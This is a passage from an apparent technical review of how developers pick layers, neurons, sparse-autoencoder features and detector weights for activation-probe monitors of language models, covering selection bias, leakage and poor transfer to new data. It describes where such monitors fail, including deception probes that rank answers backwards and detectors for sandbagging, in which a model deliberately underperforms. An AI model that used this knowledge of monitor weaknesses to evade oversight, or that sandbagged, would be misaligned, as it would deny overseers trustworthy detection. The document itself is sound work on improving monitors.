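Acharya and colleagues measured the inflation directly. Their probes predicted facts about the spelling of a word, such as its last letter, from a model's activations. For each of 11 tasks, they had about 800 examples, which they divided into three folds so that no word appeared in more than one. They scored each model in two ways. In the first, they averaged the accuracy over the three folds at each layer and reported the highest average. In the second, they chose the layer for each fold using only the accuracies on the other two folds, then averaged the three resulting accuracies.

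The first method gave higher accuracy, but only by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Acharya and colleagues had decided beforehand to restate their earlier results if the average inflation exceeded 0.03 and rose with the depth of the model, but neither happened.

These figures fit the simple model of correlated errors. An accuracy of 80% on 800 examples has a standard error of 0.014. The highest-scoring of 12 equally accurate layers would score 0.023 above its true accuracy if the layers' errors were independent, and 0.005 above it if the errors had a correlation of 0.95. Most of the measured range lies between those values.

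The measurement has small biases in both directions. The second method chooses layers using two folds instead of three, so it sometimes picks a slightly worse layer, which makes the difference look larger. The test fold also has some influence on the choice of layer, which makes the difference look smaller. When fold A is the test fold, for example, the choice depends on accuracy on fold B, which comes from a probe trained on folds A and C. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and did not run a fully nested version. They treat 0.019 as an indication of how far layer selection can move their results.

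### Why a flat plateau is unstable but harmless

Di Cicco's study shows how much the chosen layer can vary without affecting performance. The task was to predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming problem would pass its tests, using only the activations at the last token of the prompt. The model solved 178 of the 444 problems. Each sweep compared 40 configurations, combining eight layers with five penalty strengths.

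Di Cicco randomly split the problems into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this 50 times. Each time, Di Cicco chose the layer and penalty by five-fold cross-validation within the training set, then scored the selected probe once on the test set.

| Layer | Times chosen, out of 50 | Mean cross-validated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 13 | 0.877 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.878 |
| 31 | 4 | 0.876 |
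| 32 | 3 | 0.876 |
| 33 | 8 | 0.877 |
| 34 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 35 | 2 | 0.873 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.873 |

The procedure selected every layer at least twice, and it selected the most common one less than a third of the time. Even so, the average test AUROC of the whole procedure was 0.881 (95% CI ±0.008).

The last column of the table explains both results, because the best and worst layers differ by only 0.005. A cross-validated AUROC from 355 training problems has a standard error of about 0.02 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. Even if two layers' errors have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a standard error of 0.006, and the worst layer would beat the best about one time in five. A different random split can therefore easily change which layer wins. But choosing the worst layer every time would lower the AUROC by only about 0.005, so the instability has almost no effect on performance.

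Di Cicco's figures are evidence of stability, but they don't measure how much selecting the best layer inflates its score. The test AUROC of 0.881 is slightly higher than the best layer's cross-validated 0.878, probably because the final probes trained on all 355 problems and the cross-validation probes trained on only 284. The confidence interval covers only the average over 50 splits of the same 444 problems. The uncertainty about new problems of the same kind is closer to ±0.035.

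Probe performance can be similar across all layers of a network. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a user has provided enough information for an answer. When they trained and tested on conversations of the same kind, the AUROC stayed between 0.885 and 0.934 across all layers. Choosing a layer at random would therefore have lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.05 compared with the best layer.

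When several layers score about equally well, there is little reason to interpret the top-scoring layer as the place where the model represents a concept, because a different layer would often score highest on another sample of the same data. For a monitor, the choice among these layers doesn't matter as long as they also perform equally well on the data the monitor will run on.

### A sweep with two positive examples

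Bonás and colleagues' layer sweep on Qwen3.5-9B had only two unsafe responses in its validation set, so the score was far too noisy to tell the layers apart. The winning layer still had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, the highest of the three models in the study. Ministral-3-8B reached 85.3% with 318 unsafe responses, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.7% with 1,715.

A balanced accuracy of 96.9% means that the probe caught both unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe ones. Its ordinary accuracy was 93.8%, while labelling every response safe would have given 99.9%. Any layers that caught both unsafe responses could differ in balanced accuracy only through their false alarm rates.

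Bonás and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data to see how much a result varies. They built each sample by drawing whole families of related scenarios. Of 10,000 samples, 3,491 contained no unsafe response, so balanced accuracy was undefined for them. That is about the expected share, because both unsafe responses belonged to the same one of 11 families, and the chance that 11 random draws all miss that family is (10/11)¹¹, or 35%.

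The remaining draws all contained the same two positives. An interval calculated from them can look narrow because it doesn't reflect what the probe would do with a different unsafe response. Bonás and colleagues warn that even narrow intervals are limited evidence here, and that none of their intervals account for the choice of the best layer from many.

Layer 18 worked for its intended purpose, steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering there raised the model's rate of unsafe tool calls from zero to about 77%. That result is not evidence that layer 18 is a good place for a monitor. In *Probing and Steering*, layer 20 was best for detecting high-stakes situations and layer 19 for detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claims), but steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10.

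### Layers that differ on new data

Layers that do similarly well on the validation data can be far apart on data of a different kind.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) provides the clearest example. Some fact-checking systems use a language model to split a text into separate claims before checking each one. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct short biographies in which one year was wrong and told it that it could correct mistakes. The model wrote the original year from memory in 108 claims and copied the altered year in 62. Yen then tested whether a probe trained only on another task could distinguish the two groups. In that task, the model answered questions from passages that sometimes contradicted what it had learned.

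Two common criteria, accuracy on held-out training-task examples and a measure of how well the two classes separate, selected layer 20. On the biography claims, the probe on that layer had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.98 for the probe on layer 28, the last in the model.

The developer originally chose the layer using a flawed split of the training-task data, with nearly identical examples on both sides. Correcting the split would not have helped, because average held-out accuracy was still higher on layer 20 (0.88) than on layer 28 (0.82) with a proper split. More validation data from the training task would only have made the developer more confident in layer 20.

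Yen also tested the probes on a second comparison, between claims that contradicted the biography and claims that were faithful to it.

| Layer | AUROC, contradicting vs faithful claims | AUROC, original vs altered year | Random directions on the year comparison, 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
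| 28 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Layer 18 would have been a good choice for the first comparison but a poor one for the second. The AUROCs of adjacent layers 19 and 20 differ by 0.28 on the year comparison. Chance variation in the claims does not explain these differences. When Yen had the model regenerate the claims five times, the AUROC on any one layer had a standard deviation of at most 0.025.

Layer 20 also contained information about whether a year had been altered. Probes that Yen trained directly on the biography claims distinguished original from altered years with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every layer. The probe trained on the other task had learned a direction that worked for that task but was poorly aligned with the difference between original and altered years.

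However, a high AUROC on one layer is weaker evidence than it seems. Yen scored 1,000 random directions on each layer, and on layer 28 the middle 95% had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 for the year comparison. Yen suggests, but has not tested, that the claims vary strongly along a few directions that happen to separate the two groups. A random direction that partly lines up with one of these would then have an AUROC far above or far below 0.5, even if it had nothing to do with conflict.

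Sweeping across layers makes such accidents more likely. The 95% ranges of AUROCs for random directions were 0.6 to 0.9 wide, depending on the layer. If a useless probe's AUROC on each of 21 layers were an independent draw from ranges like these, its best layer would average an AUROC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. After correcting for the 21 layers, Yen found that only layer 28 did significantly better than random directions, and only under two of three ways of generating them. That layer also partly distinguished faithful claims by which version of the biography and instruction they came from (AUROC 0.76), so some of its signal may have little to do with conflict.

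For these claims, the selection regret is about 0.35, the amount by which a monitor on layer 28 would have outscored one on layer 20. Layer 28 is much less certain to be better for another kind of conflict, because an accidental alignment on one dataset may not recur on another. Yen concludes that no rule for choosing the layer was reliable in this setting, which covers one model and a small set of claims about years.

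*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that, in image recognition, classifiers trained on intermediate layers often handled changed data better than classifiers trained on the last layer before the output, which is the conventional choice. Later layers may be more closely adapted to the training data. The finding isn't a general rule for language models, since Yen's best layer was the last one and the best layers for detecting prompt injection ranged from very early to late.

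### Overriding the validation score

von Klinski and colleagues decided not to trust their own rule for two of the eight existing lie-detection probes they tested on Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the eight ended up on layers 18 to 34 of 80. For the other two, both designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the earliest layers with the maximum validation AUROC were 4 and 5.

One of these probes was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The other used the difference between a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was being deceptive. Validation examples held out from such data are built the same way, so an early layer that still mostly reflects the prompt's wording may separate them perfectly. If it does, the earliest-maximum rule cannot select a deeper layer.

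von Klinski and colleagues instead chose the layers with the highest scores on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had originally done. This moved the probes to layers 22 and 36. It gave these two probes an advantage over the others, as von Klinski and colleagues note, because the role-play data were closer to the final test.

In that test, the model answered questions either as itself or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The first probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones rose from 0.645 on layer 4 to 0.862 on layer 22. The second probe's fell from 0.470 on layer 5 to 0.196 on layer 36, where it ranked most pairs backwards.

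Reversing the second probe's sign would turn 0.196 into 0.804, but it would not help in general. When the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, the probe on layer 36 had an AUROC of 0.655, which the reversal would have lowered to 0.345. The later layers carried stronger signals than the early ones, but those signals didn't consistently track truth. Choosing the layer on a more realistic dataset rescued one probe on one test, but it could not correct a probe that had learned the wrong distinction. Many of the eight probes had this problem when the test data changed.

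### Whether layer choice can explain poor transfer

Some published failures of probes on new data might be due to the choice of layer. Kamiński and colleagues reply that their way of choosing layers could only have made transfer to new data look better. In one experiment, they trained a probe on all but one type of unanswerable question, tested it on the remaining type, and reported the score of the layer that did best on that test. This score is an upper bound on what any of the layers achieved, so if it is poor, a different selection rule would not have helped.

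The reasoning holds for results obtained this way. It also means that when a layer is chosen on the target data, a poor score is more informative than a good one, because the search can produce a high score by chance, as Yen's results with random directions suggest.

For their main transfer comparisons, Kamiński and colleagues used one common layer per model, chosen for the best average performance within datasets. That layer may not be the best for transfer between datasets. With four datasets, probes transferred between maths problems with missing information and passages without the answer at AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.94. Adding two more datasets changed the common layer in three of the six models, for example from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. The transfer AUROCs for the same pairs of datasets then ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, although the training method had not changed.

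The choice of layer also affected Kamiński and colleagues' conclusions. They had set a criterion in advance for whether different types of unanswerable question had separate representations, based on how far scores fell between datasets. Four of six models met this criterion at the common layer, but all six did when they chose each probe's layer using only its training dataset. The second method is closer to a developer's situation, because developers can't choose a layer using data from attacks or failures that haven't happened yet. The researchers leave the question of separate representations unresolved for one type, questions to which nobody knows the answer, partly because the result depends on the layer.

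Their conversation experiment shows roughly how much of the loss in AUROC comes from choosing the wrong layer. Probes trained on single questions had to detect whether a conversation still lacked necessary information. Even on the layers that suited this new task best, they reached AUROCs of only 0.77 to 0.85, compared with about 0.93 for probes trained on conversations, so layer choice cannot explain 0.09 to 0.16 of the loss. But in three of the four models, the single-question probes had AUROCs of only 0.20 to 0.55 on the middle and late layers, where they had performed best on their original task. A developer who selected one of those layers would have lost at least another 0.2, which is selection regret.

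A monitor that read the better layers might still have been unreliable. Those layers were the first one or two in the network, and Kamiński and colleagues found that the signal there came partly from surface features of the text.

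## Choosing neurons and features

A monitor can read a whole layer, but many developers keep only a small set of neurons or features, either to save computation or to learn which parts of the model carry the signal. Choosing neurons or features leaves far more room for overfitting than choosing a layer. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 34 layers and 348,160 neurons, counting only the units inside each layer's feed-forward network. Developers usually have hundreds to a few thousand labelled examples.

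Overfitting depends on how many neurons a monitor combines as well as how many candidates the developer searches. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign examples, and nothing in the model is related to the labels. The best of 80 independent layers would have an AUROC of about 0.53 on those examples, and the best of 348,160 independent neurons about 0.56, because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. A single neuron with an AUROC of 0.56 would not mislead anyone. But a monitor that adds many selected neurons together also adds up their chance differences between harmful and benign examples, so its AUROC on those examples can be higher.

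### Selecting features before cross-validating

Suppose the developer ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between harmful and benign examples. The developer keeps the top m and adds up their activations, reversing the sign of any neuron that is lower on harmful examples. If every neuron is independent noise, the sum's AUROC on the same examples is about

AUROC ≈ Φ( z̄ √(m/n) )

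Here n is the number of examples in each class, z̄ is the average size of the selected differences, measured in standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 10,000 neurons and 50 examples per class, the top 20 neurons have a z̄ of about 3.4, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. With Gemma's 348,160 neurons and 1,000 examples per class, the top 35 have a z̄ of about 4.1, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. On fresh examples, both monitors would have an AUROC of 0.5.

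Cross-validation does not reveal the problem if the developer selects the neurons before splitting the data into folds. The developer picked these neurons because their activations differed between the classes across the whole dataset, so they also tend to differ within each held-out fold. A probe trained on four folds will therefore do well on the fifth, even though its weights did not depend on the fifth fold's labels. To avoid this bias, the developer has to repeat the ranking inside each round of cross-validation, using only the training folds. The average AUROC in the noise example would then be about 0.5.

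The error was common in early research on diagnosing cancer from gene activity. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, demonstrated it using measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 tissue samples, 40 from colon tumours and 22 normal. They shuffled the labels to produce 20 datasets with nothing to learn. On each one, they trained a support vector machine and repeatedly discarded the genes with the smallest weights. When they applied leave-one-out cross-validation to the classifier alone, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and roughly 10% with eight. When they repeated the gene selection inside each fold, the error was between 40% and 45%.

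With the real labels, the bias was smaller but still large enough to change the conclusion. A three-gene classifier had an apparent error of 6.5% on the colon samples, while the corrected error levelled off at about 15%. On a leukaemia dataset, the apparent error was zero and the corrected error about 5%. Averaging over many random splits does not remove the bias. An earlier study of the same data averaged its test error over 200 splits, but it had selected the genes on all the samples, so every test set had already influenced the selection.

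*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes this error from a milder one, in which the developer ranks the features on training data only, but uses validation data to decide how many to keep and then reports the chosen set's validation score. The developer is then choosing among a few dozen nested sets instead of all possible sets, so the inflation resembles that of a layer sweep. In 2006, a fairly large number of publications still contained the more severe error, although researchers knew about it.

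Developers of monitors can easily make the same mistake. Activations for every neuron take up a lot of storage, so developers may rank the neurons once on all the labelled data, save only the best few hundred, and run every later experiment on the reduced file. Splitting that file into training and test sets doesn't remove the leak, because the test examples' labels were already used to choose the neurons.

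### The L1 penalty and correlated neurons

L1-penalised logistic regression selects neurons and trains the probe in a single step. It chooses the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·xᵢ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first sum measures how badly the probe predicts each label yᵢ from the activations xᵢ. The penalty grows by λ for every unit of a weight's absolute value, so a neuron keeps a non-zero weight only if that weight reduces the prediction loss faster than it increases the penalty. With a large λ, almost all the weights are exactly zero.

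L1 selection is arbitrary when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all make the same predictions and have the same L1 penalty of 2λ, so the objective is equal for all three. If the neurons are near-copies instead, the one that fits the training sample slightly better usually gets most or all of the weight, and it could be the other neuron in a different sample. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 4λ for (2, 0) but only 2λ for (1, 1), so it spreads the weight across both neurons. The elastic net combines the two penalties, which keeps the selection sparse but makes correlated neurons more likely to be selected together.

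### Hallucination neurons and their re-examination

The best-known recent use of this method is the search for neurons that predict hallucination, when a model states something false as fact. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution to its layer's output, relative to the size of the whole output, and averaged this separately over the words that state the answer and over the remaining words. They then trained an L1-penalised classifier to pick out the answer words of hallucinated responses, and named the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

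Gao and colleagues chose the penalty that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The TriviaQA score doesn't measure detection, so the selected set is a compromise between detecting well and preserving the model's performance when the neurons are suppressed.

In Gemma 3 4B, the method selected about 0.01% of the neurons, or roughly 35. A classifier using them was right 76.9% of the time on TriviaQA, against 62.0% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. It was also right about 71% of the time on other general questions (NQ-Open), on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and on questions about non-existent things. Selection leakage cannot explain those three results, because Gao and colleagues trained the classifier only on TriviaQA. The method failed in one case, when the Llama-3.1-8B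 classifier was right 43.1% of the time on questions about non-existent things, below its random baseline of 50.6%.

Nine months later, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether the selected neurons were special. They ran a version of the method on Gemma 3 4B and a medical variant of that model, with 2,000 questions from each of three datasets. For Gemma 3 4B, they counted how many selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron. They also repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples of the training data and measured the overlap between each pair of selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. They then trained an L2-penalised probe and counted how many of the L1 neurons were among those with the largest weights.

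| Dataset | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled selections | Also ranked highly with an L2 penalty | AUROC on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% | 0.820 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% | 0.974 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% | 0.628 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were closely related to a neuron outside the selection. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 have about six in common, so resampling the same data replaced about four of the ten neurons. Selections from new data would probably overlap even less, because bootstrap samples of one dataset share many examples.

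Detection still replicated, with a held-out AUROC that was high on two datasets and above chance on the third. The medical model showed the same pattern. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the method finds some of the neurons that carry information about hallucination, but that the neurons listed in one run should not be taken as the only ones that do.

Selections from different datasets overlapped less than selections from resamples of the same dataset. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons (an overlap of 0.29), TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Four is far more than chance would produce from 348,160 candidates, so TriviaQA and BioASQ do have something in common. But even selections from the same dataset had an overlap of only 0.45 to 0.69, so some of the disagreement between datasets would occur even if hallucination worked identically in all of them.

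The same caution applies to *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026). Vaddi and Vaddi trained L1-penalised classifiers on six kinds of task in five models and found an average AUROC of 0.783 on the same kind of task but only 0.563 on a different kind. They infer that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons. But when they retrained each classifier with five random seeds, the sets of selected neurons had an average overlap of 0.467, with a range of 0.351 to 0.640. A classifier that relies on an arbitrary few of many related neurons could transfer badly even if the domains shared most of their relevant neurons. The tasks also differed from each other much more than the three question-answering datasets did. They included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a "hallucination" was a wrong answer.

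### Selected neurons against random ones

Gao and colleagues' random baseline shows that selection helps when the monitor reads only a few dozen neurons. It doesn't show that the remaining neurons lack the signal, because a larger random set might do just as well. Two later studies tested this by varying the size of the set.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether four models would answer medical questions wrongly, using about 21,000 examples per model. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each one alone separated right from wrong answers. Probes on the top-ranked neurons clearly outperformed probes on random neurons only when each used fewer than about 50 neurons. By about 300 neurons, the two performed equally well.

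In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) ranked neurons across all layers using 8,000 factual statements, and repeated the ranking inside each fold of cross-validation. They kept as many neurons as there are numbers in the model's activation vector (about 4,000) and compared them with 50 random sets of the same size. The random sets had a slightly higher average AUROC in all three models.

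| Task | Model | Neurons in random set | AUROC, selected neurons | AUROC, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | BioMistral-7B | 500 | 0.808 | 0.807 |
| Medical questions | Meditron-7B | 500 | 0.796 | 0.789 |
| Medical questions | PMC-LLaMA-7B | 500 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Medical questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 500 | 0.863 | 0.859 |
| General facts | Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
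| General facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| General facts | Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

The ranking carried some information, since probes on the lowest-ranked neurons had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.52. A likely explanation is that the top-ranked neurons largely repeat one another, while a random set of thousands contains enough informative neurons and more variety. A method that scores each neuron separately cannot account for this redundancy.

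Selection had a clearer benefit in small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA using neurons they had selected on factual statements. They compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. The selected neurons beat the random average in every model at every size, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets. This gain cannot come from leakage, since the selection used a different dataset. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, selection helped for sets of up to 64 neurons in one model and up to 128 in another, but it didn't help at any size in the third.

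These comparisons suggest checking selected neurons against random sets of the same size. Random selection doesn't use the labels, so it cannot overfit to them. In Vankadaru and colleagues' experiments, probes on 500 random neurons scored higher than probes on the whole layer in every model, by 0.007 to 0.044, presumably because a probe with fewer weights had less room to overfit its training data. If a selected set of several hundred neurons scores far above random sets of the same size, the developer should check for leakage. The developer still has to choose the number of neurons, and should do so on validation data.

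All of this evidence concerns wrong answers to factual questions. Other behaviours might depend on fewer neurons, in which case random sets would do worse.

### Unstable selections and accurate monitors

The selected neurons can change with every resample while the monitor's accuracy barely changes, much as the best layer changed from split to split in Di Cicco's study of code correctness. If twenty neurons carry nearly the same information, any few of them will make a good probe. A list of selected neurons is therefore a poor guide to whether the monitor works, and the list may not be unique even when the AUROC is high.

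Cavus and colleagues selected neurons separately on NQ-Open and on BioASQ. The two sets shared no neurons, yet the NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Vankadaru and colleagues found a similar pattern within single models. The top 50 neurons at one token position had an overlap of only 0.004 to 0.032 with the top 50 at another, but a measure of how similarly the activations were arranged stayed between 0.86 and 0.95.

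Instability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret or manipulate particular neurons. It can also matter for a monitor when the data change. A correlation of 0.7 between two neurons means they share only about half their variance, and they may respond differently to text unlike the training data. Two selections that look equivalent on validation data could then perform very differently in deployment, as neighbouring layers did in Yen's experiments. The transfer results hint at this. The probe trained on BioASQ had an AUROC of 0.969 there but only 0.626 on TriviaQA, a drop that could not have been seen in BioASQ validation scores. The TriviaQA probe did better on BioASQ (0.868) than on its own test data (0.811).

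Developers can check for this risk with little compute by resampling the data and rerunning the selection, which shows how many sets of neurons or features are roughly equivalent. This check doesn't show which of those sets will still work well on new data.

### Stability selection

In stability selection, the developer repeats the selection on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the neurons selected in most of them. A neuron that was selected because of a quirk in a few examples will usually not be selected when those examples are missing.

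Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied this to made-up references in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They studied Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons each, or 1,769,472 candidates, and looked separately for neurons that predict errors in a citation's title, authors, year, venue and digital identifier. They first fitted an elastic net, mostly L1 with a small L2 term, and chose its penalty by balancing validation AUROC against the number of neurons kept. They then repeated the fit on 20 random samples of half the training data. They kept only neurons that had positive weights and were selected in more than 60% of the samples (at least 13 of 20). This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for identifiers.

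A published bound limits the expected number of false selections, E[V]:

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

Here q is the average number of neurons selected per sample, π is the share of samples in which a neuron must be selected, and p is the number of candidates. With π = 0.6 and p = 1,769,472, the bound is below one when q is below about 595. Chen and colleagues report that the bound was well below one in their study. For titles, 224 neurons each appeared in more than 60% of the samples, so q must have been at least 134 and the bound at least 0.05.

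The bound assumes that the selection is equally likely to pick any irrelevant neuron, which is doubtful when neurons are correlated. Chen and colleagues also shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, and no neuron passed the 60% rule. This test does not rely on the bound's assumption, because shuffling the labels leaves the correlations between neurons intact.

Stability selection can also reject useful neurons. If a pure L1 penalty always picks exactly one of three interchangeable neurons, each appears in about a third of the samples and all three fail the rule, even though the group is informative. The L2 term makes this less likely. For a monitor, losing such a group could be worse than keeping a few useless neurons, which would receive little weight.

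A stable neuron is one whose link to the label holds throughout the training data, but stability there doesn't show whether the link holds in other data. Chen and colleagues also trained probes on whole layers. These probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the kind of citation error they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other kinds. Resampling title errors could not have shown that a probe trained on them is nearly useless for detecting wrong years.

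### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, most zero for any given text. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The longer list makes the selection problem worse. If a developer tests 32,768 useless features at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,600 will pass by chance.

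Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled for this with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but contain no additional information about the label. Enkhbayar trained an L1-penalised classifier on the originals and copies together, and gave each feature a score equal to the absolute weight of the original minus that of its copy:

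Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The method selects features above the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This keeps the expected share of false selections below 10%.

Enkhbayar applied the method to film reviews in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to find features related to whether a review was positive. Enkhbayar first kept the 512 most active features, a step that uses no labels and so adds no selection bias, and 129 of these passed the test. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but that goes beyond the evidence, because a useful feature can fail the test if a correlated feature gets the weight instead. The 10% guarantee depends on treating feature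 values as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation because most of them are zero. The only performance figure is 77.4% accuracy on the training data, so the study doesn't show whether the filter would improve a monitor.

Developers also choose among autoencoders of different sizes, and between autoencoder probes and ordinary ones. A large family of autoencoder probes could appear better because it has more chances at a high test score. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) avoids this by comparing two toolkits, one with autoencoder probes and one without. It uses validation AUROC to choose a method from each toolkit, then compares only the chosen methods' test AUROCs. Adding a method therefore improves a toolkit's result only if developers can tell from validation data when to use it.

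### Principal components for deception probes

Principal component analysis reduces the number of candidates without using labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each component combines all the neurons in a layer, so the developer doesn't have to pick between near-identical neurons, but still has to decide which components to keep.

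Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Without any selection, the probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Probes trained on the new datasets, using the top 100 components of the role-play data, had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950. Those components therefore contained the necessary information, but training on role-play had combined them in a way that didn't transfer.

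Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better subset. They started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

A search that adds 15 components from 100, one at a time, compares about 1,400 subsets, so selection would be expected to inflate the best score somewhat. Yoo and Skapars largely removed this inflation by selecting components on four-fifths of the new dataset and scoring them on the remaining fifth. They still describe the result as an upper bound, because the selection used labelled examples of the kind of deception that the monitor was supposed to handle without them. A developer with such labels could train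 on them instead, which worked at least as well. The bound is not strict, because this kind of search can miss the best subset.

The gaps of 0.22 and 0.23 are estimates of selection regret. Simple rules that need no target labels did not close these gaps. Keeping the components with the most variance fell far short on both harder datasets. Keeping those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did about as well as no selection, which suggests the probe relied most on features specific to role-play.

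Yoo and Skapars got better results by giving a language model the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and asking it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the highest observed rating in two separate runs. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, closing 78% of the gap, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. They gave the language model no examples from the new datasets, so a developer could use this method before deployment.

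Even this result may depend on information that a developer wouldn't have. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because it had the highest AUROC across domains in an earlier study. If those domains resembled the three test datasets, the choice of layer relied on the kind of data that the selection of components was meant to avoid.

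## Choosing weights, probe designs and seeds, by hand and by automated search

A monitor can use every layer at once, or combine a probe's score with that of a separate classifier, but the developer then has to choose how much weight each part gets. The developer also chooses the pooling rule, the probe design and the random seed.

The number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of detectors. If weights add up to 1 and move in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to weight two detectors and 92,378 ways to weight ten. Many of these weightings are nearly the same, but tuning the weights of ten detectors can still fit chance features of a validation set far more closely than tuning the weights of two.

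### Combining layers and detectors

One way to avoid choosing a layer is to let training weight all of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this for Anthropic's system against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their probe reads all L layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at each token t:

score(t) = w₁·φ₁(t) + w₂·φ₂(t) + … + w_L·φ_L(t) + b

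Here φ₁(t) is the vector of activations at the first layer, w₁ is the vector of weights for that layer, and b is a constant. Such a probe has about 188,000 weights on a model with 46 layers of 4,096 neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues learned the layer weights from training conversations labelled by a larger classifier, without using any validation data. If so many weights overfit, they overfit to the training data, and the overfitting will show up on any held-out set.

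Cunningham and colleagues compared probe designs on about 7,000 attacks by red-teamers, people who try to break a model's safeguards. None of them had contributed training data. With thresholds set for 0.1% refusals on ordinary chat, the all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers consistently missed more. If the attacks were independent, the 1.4% would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one person's attacks are often variations on the same idea.

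The same attacks also determined one of the weights. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of detectors with the formula

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the two detectors' scores. For each pair, they chose the α that let through the fewest attacks on the test set, so the reported results for the combinations are slightly too good. The bias is probably small, because similar values of α flag nearly the same conversations. For the best combination, the probe with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, equal weights did almost as well as the tuned ones.

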